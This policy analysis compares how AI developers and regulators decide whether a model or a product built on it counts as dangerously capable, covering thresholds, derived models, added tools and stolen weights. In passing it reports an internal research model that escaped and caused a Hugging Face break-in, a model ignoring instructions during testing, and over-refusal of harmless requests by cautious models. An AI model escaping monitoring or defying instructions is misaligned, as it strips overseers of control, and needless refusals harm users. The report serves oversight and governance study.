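OpenAI adds a footnote about models that it distills, fine-tunes or quantizes from an earlier one. Distilling means training a model, usually a smaller one, on a larger model's outputs. Quantizing means storing the weights less precisely so that the model is cheaper to run. If the earlier model did not cross the High threshold, the new model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly.

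This is a practical rule for a company that updates its models constantly, but it can miss small increases that add up. Suppose High begins at 100 on an imaginary scale, and OpenAI has rated a model at 90 as below it. Three rounds of fine-tuning then add 4 points each. No single increase looks significant, but the last model is at 102, which is above the threshold for High.

OpenAI avoided this mistake with ChatGPT agent by reasoning that several small improvements could together push a model past the threshold. OpenAI hasn't said whether it made the agent's model by fine-tuning o3. If it did, it could have used the footnote to argue for adding no safeguards, but it took the more cautious course.

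The footnote doesn't cover the opposite case, in which the earlier model was High. OpenAI has no rule that a model derived from a High model is presumed High until tests show otherwise. This gap matters for small models such as GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which OpenAI rated below High although it is the smaller version of a High model. OpenAI tested Spark before rating it, but the framework would have required those tests only if Spark had a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, which is also what the tests were meant to find out.

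### Google's and Anthropic's wording

Google DeepMind defines its critical capability levels for "frontier AI models or systems", but its procedures mostly apply to models. According to its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, it runs early-warning tests for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. It assesses later versions again if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. It checks for such changes with general tests of abilities such as coding and reasoning, for example at the end of a training run.

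Google used this approach for Gemini 3 Pro itself. It ran its full set of weapons-related tests on a slightly earlier version and only limited tests on the final one, because general tests had shown no material change. The two sets of weights therefore shared one assessment. This is reasonable for nearly identical versions, but it relies on general tests to detect a change in a specialized and dangerous skill.

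A better reasoning mode could count as a material increase in performance even if Google didn't retrain the model, so a company that checks mainly when a training run ends could miss it.

Google's duty to reassess a model ends when it retires the model or deploys a more capable one. This makes sense if the newer model is clearly below the critical level, because the older one is then very probably below it too. But if Google can't rule out that the newer model has reached that level, the older one might be close to it as well, and reassessing it would be more useful than before.

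Google released Deep Think under version 2.0 of its rules, which Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page dates to February 2025. Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels, which apply only in certain domains and don't settle whether Google should rate a model and its reasoning modes separately.

Anthropic's policy has always been the most clearly about models. In the 2025 version, a model needed a full assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines training compute with efficiency gains, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation. The six-month rule matters for products because it accounted for new tools and prompting methods, which can make an old model more dangerous.

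Under version 3.3, a new model that is only modestly better than those Anthropic has already analyzed may not need its own risk analysis. But Anthropic must revisit older models in its periodic Risk Reports, even when it hasn't changed them.

The companies differ more on when to test than on what to test. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, they share an intention not to underestimate "the full capabilities of the model". A developer that follows this principle can't rate a model by the least capable product built on it.

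### What California requires for a modified model

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It has no separate category for agents or other products.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must include the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

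SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides when a modification is large enough to need a report. Training a model further to operate a computer would probably qualify if it significantly changed the model's abilities. Connecting a model to a browser without further training is harder to classify, because the developer has modified the product but arguably not the model.

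Large developers must also follow the framework they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The developer's own definitions therefore have legal weight. If a company promises to reassess a model whenever it adds powerful tools, it could break the law by failing to do so. With a narrower promise, it could add the same tools without a new report.

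### How the EU separates a model from a system

The EU AI Act treats a model as one component of an AI system, which also needs other parts, such as a user interface. In these terms, gpt-5-thinking is a model and ChatGPT is a system that uses it.

The EU AI Act applies its rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, to systems, and its rules for the largest dangers to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity.

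A model counts as general-purpose "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". A developer therefore can't avoid these duties by offering the model only inside a chatbot, or gain a separate status for it by selling it as an agent. The product still matters to the assessment, because a model may create more risk in a system that lets it act.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines define a model much more broadly than as a single set of weights. If a developer trains a model further after its main large training run, the Commission generally regards the result as the same model. If ChatGPT agent's model and o3 came from the same main run, they could be one model for EU purposes, even though OpenAI rated them differently. As a rough guide, another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for its own version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing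 used to train the original.

### OpenAI's framework for regulators

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second framework to meet its duties in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document applies parts of that approach to specific legal requirements, and its scope is closer to the usual model-level commitment.

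| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | New or updated deployments that might reach a threshold | Models that meet the legal definitions |
| Computing limit | None | The limits in the two laws |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
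| Levels | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3, with Tiers 2 and 3 close to High and Critical in biology and cybersecurity |
| Safeguards | Requirements for each threshold | "Appropriate" measures suited to the model and its deployment |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. Its tiers describe what "the model" can do, and OpenAI again treats a model as over a threshold when it can't rule that out.

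In the framework, OpenAI also promises to update its report on a model covered by the EU Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. This could happen because further training materially changes the model's capabilities, or because a change in how the model is used or integrated into OpenAI's systems materially increases the risk. An unchanged model could therefore need an updated report if OpenAI puts it in a new agent.

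OpenAI will also consider every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer under the EU code of practice. The first exception could leave reports on older models out of date, because new evidence may suggest that a model was more dangerous than OpenAI had thought even if its capabilities have stayed the same.

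These promises about updates concern the EU. For California, OpenAI doesn't define "substantially modified", although SB 53 requires developers to explain how they decide. The closest it comes is a list of occasions for lighter tests, including the release of an updated model. Such a test could lead OpenAI to update a report, but OpenAI doesn't say how large a change has to be.

OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as the document it must publish under California's SB 53. This may have weakened the legal force of the older Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, relied on a rule about safeguards for internal use that appears only in the Preparedness Framework. A court might still consider that framework's promises, since SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But a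 direct claim that OpenAI broke the framework required by SB 53 now has to rely on the Frontier Governance Framework's vaguer language.

### Reviews before release

A rule about deployments can miss models that a company never plans to release. The model most responsible for the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was an internal research model with no planned release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an account of OpenAI's later reforms. The Preparedness Framework could have covered this model if it counted as a significant internal agent or if OpenAI chose to assess it during development, but coverage was less certain than for a frontier model planned for public release.

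OpenAI responded with rules that apply earlier in development. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 18, cites the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI now requires a new kind of monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing costs. OpenAI had not monitored the escaped model because it underestimated what the model could do.

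The new monitoring rule applies to training runs above a certain capability level, whatever product the model later goes into. OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework for this and called full safety cases an aspiration.

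In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
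| Internal deployment | Everyday work by staff, outside isolation | The model's own good behavior, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by customers | The model's own good behavior, classifiers and later investigation |

During internal deployment, a model can reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI considers this a major change in risk, even though the weights may be unchanged. It also points out that researchers sometimes run models in more powerful setups than customers can buy, such as the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. A rating based only on public products would not cover what the model can do in those setups.

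The November document therefore changes when OpenAI reviews a model and how much weight it gives the setting, but it doesn't replace ratings of models with ratings of products. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published a day earlier, still uses the High and Critical levels and has a separate section on internal deployment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the two GPT-6.2 models individually. Both are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, but only Astra is High in AI self-improvement.

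OpenAI also counts its vetted-access programs among its safeguards. Approved defenders can get stronger cybersecurity help through Daybreak, and approved life scientists can use a model called Rosalind. The November document separates the decision to limit who can use a capability from the decision about how to rate it.

### ChatGPT agent and Deep Think under each text

OpenAI and Google released their products before SB 53 took effect and shortly before August 2, 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Neither company was bound by the other's framework. But applying each framework and law to both products shows how much the wording matters.

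| Text | ChatGPT agent | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Close relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Covered as a new frontier model | Covered as a new frontier model | No new assessment unless the developer updates them or offers them differently |
| Google's procedure since version 3 | New assessment if performance rose materially | New assessment, given its large gains | The duty to reassess ends once a more capable model is out |
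| Anthropic's version 3.3 | Separate analysis only if significantly more capable than all models already analyzed | Separate analysis likely | Included in the next periodic Risk Report |
| SB 53 | Report if over the computing limit and new or substantially modified | Same | No new report |
| EU rules | Updated report if new training or integration materially raised the risk | Same | Possibly part of the same model |

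OpenAI's designation of ChatGPT agent fits its own framework. The agent ran on a new model that OpenAI planned to release, which is enough under the first example in the scope clause. The example about agentic systems fits less well, because it requires a substantial advance and the agent did little better than o3 on most biology tests, but OpenAI didn't need that example. The example about new features for an existing model would have mattered only if the weights had stayed the same.

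The framework also didn't require OpenAI to designate o3. OpenAI had assessed o3 in April, and releasing the agent neither updated o3 nor changed how OpenAI offered it. OpenAI does promise to reassess its evaluations as elicitation methods improve, which could have justified another look at o3. But that duty is weaker than a rule requiring OpenAI to review the ratings of the most closely related models when it rates one model High.

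If the agent had used o3's exact weights, OpenAI could have given the agent and o3 different safeguards, but it would have struggled to justify rating one High and the other lower. The High threshold concerns what the model can do, and OpenAI promises to test the model with strong tools and settings. Different ratings would have been especially hard to justify because developers could reach o3 through the API.

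GPT-5's fast model, gpt-5-main, raises a more serious problem with the framework's text. If it was a frontier model with any plausible chance of reaching High, the framework required OpenAI to run its automated capability tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI also promises to publish its capability evaluations for major deployments, yet it discussed no biology results for gpt-5-main. If OpenAI thought the model had no plausible chance of reaching High, it should have written that down, as it later did for Codex-Spark.

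Google's decision about Deep Think also fits a framework that applies to models, because the company had trained Deep Think further and given it new weights. The rules did not require Google to give Gemini 2.5 Pro the same rating. But the later Deep Think setting of Gemini 3 Pro has no weights of its own. A rule like OpenAI's would have required Google to include that setting when it tested the model, which is close to what Google did for most of its tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

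In August 2025, OpenAI didn't closely follow its promise to test with "the highest-capability tier of system settings". It used gpt-5-thinking's results as a proxy for those of the stronger Pro setting, even when it rated the whole GPT-5 series below High in cybersecurity.

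## When a product-level designation is sound and when it leaves a gap

A developer that designates only one product implies that people can't get the same dangerous help from related versions. Testing those versions as sold doesn't show this, because users can often add tools or longer reasoning themselves.

| Designated version | Weights compared with relatives | What it added | Relatives left out | Safeguards that followed |
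|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (biology, July 2025) | Different from o3's | Further training, visual browser, terminal, access to users' accounts | o3, o4-mini, deep research | Stricter refusals, two-stage monitoring, account bans |
| gpt-5-thinking (biology, August 2025) | Different from gpt-5-main's | Training to reason | gpt-5-main, the mini models and nano | The agent's monitors, checks on API customers; gpt-5-thinking-mini got them too |
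| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (weapons, August 2025) | Different from Gemini 2.5 Pro's | Further training, parallel reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blocking, rate limits, later review of suspicious use |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (cybersecurity, February 2026) | Different from GPT-5.2's and Codex-Spark's | Training for long coding tasks with tools | GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5.2-Codex, Codex-Spark | Monitoring, identity checks, rerouting to a weaker model |
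| GPT-5.4 Thinking (cybersecurity, March 2026) | Different from GPT-5.4 mini's | General reasoning, computer use | GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.3 Instant | Monitoring, blocking for some business customers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (biology and cybersecurity, July 2026) | Three different models | Nothing specific to one product | None in the family | A separate set for each model |
| Claude Opus 4 (weapons, May 2025) | Different from Sonnet 4's | Nothing specific to one product | Sonnet 4 | Classifiers, stronger protection of weights |
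| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (weapons, June 2026) | Shared by both | Different safeguards and access | None | Classifiers for Fable, vetting for Mythos |

In these cases, every related model left out of the designation had different weights from the designated version. When two offerings shared weights, the developer made one finding for both. Anthropic did this with Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High with or without the parallel reasoning of its Pro setting. OpenAI also ran its biology tests separately on Pro, because the model was near the threshold and parallel reasoning can raise some scores. It reused results from the ordinary setting only for more general safety tests, such as those for disallowed content.

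So none of these developers gave the same weights two different ratings. It is still unclear whether the models they left out were far enough below the threshold, including when someone adds to them.

### What users can add

A model's score on a test of dangerous capability depends on its weights, how long it reasons and which tools it has. The developer chooses the weights, but users may be able to change the other two. Designating only one product is sound if the highest score users can reach with any other version, including with tools they attach themselves, stays below the threshold.

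Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from the start of this report, sets the threshold at 60. The chat product scores 45 and the agent scores 65, so the developer designates only the agent. Both use the same weights, and programmers can also reach the chat model through the API. One of them connects it to a search engine and a terminal and writes a script that has it check its work and try again, which raises its score to 63, above the threshold.

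The programmer's tools are slightly worse than the developer's, but the score is still above the threshold. Someone blocked by the agent's safeguards could get nearly the same help from a version without them.

| Variation | Chat product | Chat model with an outsider's tools | Agent | Is it enough to designate the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights, open API | 45 | 63 | 65 | No |
| Shared weights, no API | 45 | Not available to customers | 65 | Yes for misuse by customers, no for theft |
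| Agent has its own weights, open API | 45 | 52 | 65 | Yes |
| Agent has its own weights, open API | 45 | 63 | 65 | No |

If the developer closes the API, customers can no longer connect tools to the chat model. They can still paste search results into the chat, but if that raises the score only from 45 to 50, the designation is sound. It stops being sound if the developer reopens the API or gives the chat product a browser. Someone who steals the weights can add tools even if the API stays closed.

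If the agent has its own weights, its score no longer measures what the chat model could do with the same tools. If most of the agent's advantage comes from its extra training, and the chat model reaches only 52 with the programmer's tools, the developer can leave the chat model out of the designation even with an open API. But if the chat model still reaches 63, the gap is as large as before, despite the separate weights.

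Uncertainty makes the standard stricter. If each score could be wrong by 10 points, a chat model measured at 52 might really be at 62. A developer that designates one model as a precaution, because it can't rule out the risk, has to apply the same standard to closely related models. It would then have to designate the chat model too, and could leave it out only if it scored below 50.

### How much tools and reasoning raise scores

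Published results from 2025 and 2026 show that tools and reasoning can raise scores a lot or hardly at all, depending on the task.

| What changed | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 got a web browser | SimpleQA, short factual questions | 54% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 used parallel reasoning | Biochemistry skills | 32.3% | 39.3% |
| ChatGPT agent got 30 attempts instead of 16 | An easy simulated network attack | No successes | One success |
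| ChatGPT agent got a web browser | Reproducing AI research papers | – | About the same |

The largest gain is on SimpleQA. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 answered 54 percent of the questions correctly without the web, three weeks after reporting 95.4 percent for o3 with browsing. The comparison isn't perfect, because OpenAI updates its live models and the two versions may have differed slightly. But even o3's successor, gpt-5-thinking, scored only 55 percent without the web, a gain of one point over o3, compared with about 41 points from adding a browser.

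Browsing helps more on SimpleQA than on most tests, since its questions are about facts that someone can look up. Making a biological weapon also takes practical skill, which a web page may not provide. Browsing helped somewhat on OpenAI's questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge. It didn't help on multiple-choice questions from OpenAI's interviews for research engineers, or in reproducing AI papers, even though the code for those papers was online. A developer therefore can't measure a tool's benefit once and apply the result to every kind of danger.

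More reasoning has similarly uneven effects. It raised GPT-5.5's biochemistry score by about seven points, but Google found that, for the same spending, Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse at hacking with Deep Think on. In simulated network attacks, gpt-5-thinking-mini beat the larger gpt-5-thinking, and OpenAI thought this was probably because the larger model usually stopped sooner. If that is right, the larger model's score partly reflected how long it kept working, and an outsider could raise the score by making the model continue.

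The number of attempts also matters. In OpenAI's July tests, ChatGPT agent failed all 16 attempts at an easy network attack. In August, it succeeded in one of 30. If its real success rate is one in 30, it would fail 16 times in a row about 58 percent of the time. The July result was therefore weak evidence that the agent couldn't carry out the attack, and even a low success rate matters when an attacker can keep trying.

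The cybersecurity results from February 2026 come closest to the Heron example. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3-Codex, which it designated High, passed 80 percent of its simulated networks, and that GPT-5.2 Thinking, which it did not designate High, passed 47 percent. But OpenAI hadn't run GPT-5.2 Thinking on the four newest networks, and it counted those as failures. On the 11 networks that both models attempted, GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten and GPT-5.2 Thinking passed seven. The designated model was still clearly ahead, but by a smaller margin than in the reported pass rates.

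GPT-5.2 Thinking did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on Irregular's three sets of hacking challenges, but it ran in Irregular's own agent software, while GPT-5.3-Codex ran in OpenAI's Codex software. There, GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes stopped early or output requests for hints, against its instructions, and Irregular had to restart it. This raises the concern that an outsider who builds good software around an undesignated model may get about as much from it as others get from the designated one.

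OpenAI still had better support for leaving out GPT-5.2 Thinking than for leaving out o3 in July 2025. In the simulated networks, GPT-5.2 Thinking already had hacking tools and 16 attempts, so its seven passes are some evidence of what a determined user could do. For o3, the best biology comparison was SecureBio's small set of literature questions.

### Ready-made agents

A novice who couldn't write the programmer's script might be able to use an existing agent instead. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used agents that can do general-purpose tasks and need no software engineering skill to set up. For seven of them, the source code of the software around the model is public. Nine let users choose between models from different companies, and 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools.

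These products make it harder to argue that only experts can add what an undesignated model lacks, because one skilled person can build an agent that thousands of others can use. Such an agent may also have weaker protections than the model developer's own. For example, ChatGPT agent cryptographically signs its web requests so that sites can identify it, and OpenAI blocks it from some sites associated with illegal activity. Browser Use advertises that its competing product can get around systems designed to keep bots out.

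The line between an agent and an ordinary model also became less clear. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* reports that GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with built-in computer use. Computer use had helped distinguish ChatGPT agent from o3 in July 2025, but by March 2026 it was part of the main model.

### Few agents have safety documents of their own

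Rating agents separately would require testing each one. Staufer and colleagues found that this seldom happens, at least in public. They looked for 45 kinds of information about each product, using public sources and corrections from developers, with a cutoff of December 31, 2025. Eight concerned safety, evaluation and social impact.

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Agents with a system card of their own | 4 of 30 |
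| Agents whose developers disclose no internal safety results | 25 of 30 |
| Agents with no information about outside testing | 23 of 30 |
| Agents whose developers report capability benchmarks | 9 of 30 |
| Safety fields with no public information | 135 of 240 |

The four agents with their own cards were ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high, since a case study in the same paper mentions only ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having dedicated cards. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. The share of safety fields left empty was 66 percent for business agents, 60 percent for browser agents and 44 percent for chat agents.

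An agent with an empty field may still have been tested. Developers may keep results private, and only four of the 30 gave the researchers substantive comments. The researchers also recorded information about the agent rather than the model behind it, so an agent with no results may run on a thoroughly tested model. But these were prominent products, and less prominent ones probably have less documentation.

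Some product entries in the AI Agent Index had to rely on tests of the underlying model. The *Gemini* entry, for example, covers Google's Gemini app, but the weapons and hacking evaluations it lists come from the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those evaluations can be enough if Google tested the model with tools at least as good as the app's. If it didn't, they don't show how much more the model could do with the app's tools.

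Most of the companies behind these agents don't make the underlying model, and nearly all the agents depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. For example, HubSpot's agent builder uses only OpenAI models, but HubSpot's customers configure the agents. OpenAI can't inspect every workflow, and HubSpot can't fully inspect the model. If dangerous-capability ratings applied only to finished products, many agents would have no rating. A rating for the model would cover every agent built on it, although it could miss a danger that appears only when someone combines the model with particular tools.

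### Why a developer might start with one product

Testing a product can reveal abilities that tests of the model alone would miss. For example, a test without web access could not have shown ChatGPT agent's skill at finding and comparing obscure papers. Staufer and colleagues argue more broadly that safety-critical behavior comes from planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model. A team building an agent may spend months getting these parts to work together, and a safety team that tests only the model is unlikely to repeat that effort.

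Starting with one product can also bring safeguards sooner, because a company can monitor all the traffic on one new product before it is ready to monitor everything it sells. It can also learn from the experience. The agent served as a trial for broader protection, whether or not OpenAI planned it. OpenAI reused the agent's biology monitors for gpt-5-thinking three weeks later, then enabled the same safeguards for GPT-5-Codex, a version with additional training for programming that it also treated as High in biology.

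Delaying a designation can leave older, less safe models available. OpenAI tested how often models gave safe answers to difficult prompts written by biologists, before any monitor intervened. The undesignated o3 answered safely 82.9 percent of the time, and the designated gpt-5-thinking 92.1 percent. The two models had similar biology scores, but o3 gave unsafe answers more than twice as often, so someone refused by gpt-5-thinking had a reason to try o3. Outside testers trying to produce harmful conversations also judged gpt-5-thinking the safer of the two in 60 percent of comparisons.

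Limiting a designation to one product also avoids restricting people who pose little risk. If OpenAI had applied the agent's monitors to every chat, false alarms would have blocked some harmless biology questions from a much larger group of users, many of them students.

Cautious models can also refuse too much in unrelated areas. Google DeepMind reports that Deep Think scored 9.9 percentage points below Gemini 2.5 Pro on following instructions while staying safe, and sometimes refused harmless requests. ChatGPT agent scored below o3 on part of a test for social bias, mostly because it refused questions it had enough information to answer. Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI attributes these refusals to its weapons safeguards, so they show a general risk of caution, not a known effect of the designations.

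This argument justifies lighter safeguards better than it justifies a lower rating. OpenAI treated both GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology, but on the company's questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30 percent of the time, while GPT-5.3-Codex did so 8.3 percent of the time.

### Stolen weights come without the product's limits

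Someone who steals Heron's weights escapes every product's safeguards and can connect the model to a browser. A designation that strengthens security only for the agent would protect very little, because the chat product uses the same weights.

A developer can answer this objection by fitting misuse safeguards to each product and basing security for the model weights on the most dangerous product that uses them. OpenAI, for example, describes its protection against theft as covering the weights behind "the GPT-5 models", without a separate arrangement for gpt-5-thinking.

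A product-level designation works less well when the designated product has its own weights. If the agent's model is heavily guarded and a nearly equal sibling is not, a thief will choose the sibling. Shared security for the whole family solves this, but the developer is then treating the sibling's weights as dangerous in practice, even if it doesn't formally designate them that way. Versions that developers train not to refuse, for testing, need strong security regardless of any product designation, since ordinary customers never use them.

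### Good tests should already include the tools

Critics can also argue that product designations make up for poor testing. If a developer tests a model with the best tools and the highest settings, as OpenAI promises, it should find the dangerous capability before anyone builds a product, so it could designate the model from the start.

In practice, testers don't know in advance which tools and settings work best. OpenAI warned that better supporting software or elicitation "could substantially increase observed performance" in its hacking tests. The methods also changed quickly. In August 2025, the security company Pattern Labs gave gpt-5-thinking 50 turns to solve each hacking challenge. Six months later, Irregular gave GPT-5.3-Codex up to 1,000. The challenges may have differed, but the 50-turn limit would make a model that needs 200 turns look incapable of a challenge it could solve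 under the later limit.

Testers can also be wrong about which tools a model needs to complete an attack. OpenAI designed one simulated network for models with a browser, because the attack depended on a flaw that had become public in 2025. GPT-5.3-Codex had no browser, but it found the flaw by probing the system directly and completed the attack.

Developers have taken some steps to avoid underestimating a model. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 for dangerous capabilities, it set verbosity, which controls how much the model writes, higher than API customers could. It also counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that it doesn't mistake refusal for inability. As these methods improve, product launches should reveal fewer unexpected dangers.

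Surprises will still happen, and the objection is right that if a new agent shows that existing weights can do something dangerous, the developer should update the rating of every product that uses them. If the agent has its own weights, the developer can give the older model the agent's tools and test it again. OpenAI did part of this in July 2025 by testing o3 with browsing. It didn't publish results for o3 in the agent's full setup, with the visual browser and terminal working together, so readers can't separate the effects of the agent's extra training from those of its tools.

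### Small steps across several products

OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a risk designation because small improvements had added up. Small improvements can also delay a designation if a company spreads them across chat models, agents and coding models, so that no single launch seems like the right time to make one.

OpenAI's coding models show how this can happen. OpenAI described GPT-5-Codex as stronger in cybersecurity than its predecessors but below High. It rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High too, despite that model's much higher scores on hacking puzzles. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* then reported "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities" in GPT-5.2-Codex, again without a High rating. OpenAI gave the High rating to its next coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

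This sequence doesn't prove that OpenAI acted too late. OpenAI compared each model with fixed thresholds, not only with the previous release, and fixed thresholds are the main protection against small increases adding up unnoticed. Progress was also uneven, as GPT-5.2-Codex passed one fewer simulated network than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The large gain came with GPT-5.3-Codex, the model OpenAI designated.

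Fixed thresholds work only if the developer tests every model that might cross them. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, but it published no such check for biology when it released gpt-5-main.

A developer can also let a designation carry over to later versions, as OpenAI did when it gave GPT-5-Codex GPT-5's biology rating. The new model's extra training mostly taught it to write code in a more human style, so there was little reason to think it had become less capable in biology. Carrying the rating forward meant OpenAI didn't have to prove the danger again after each small change, but this approach doesn't cover older models such as o3.
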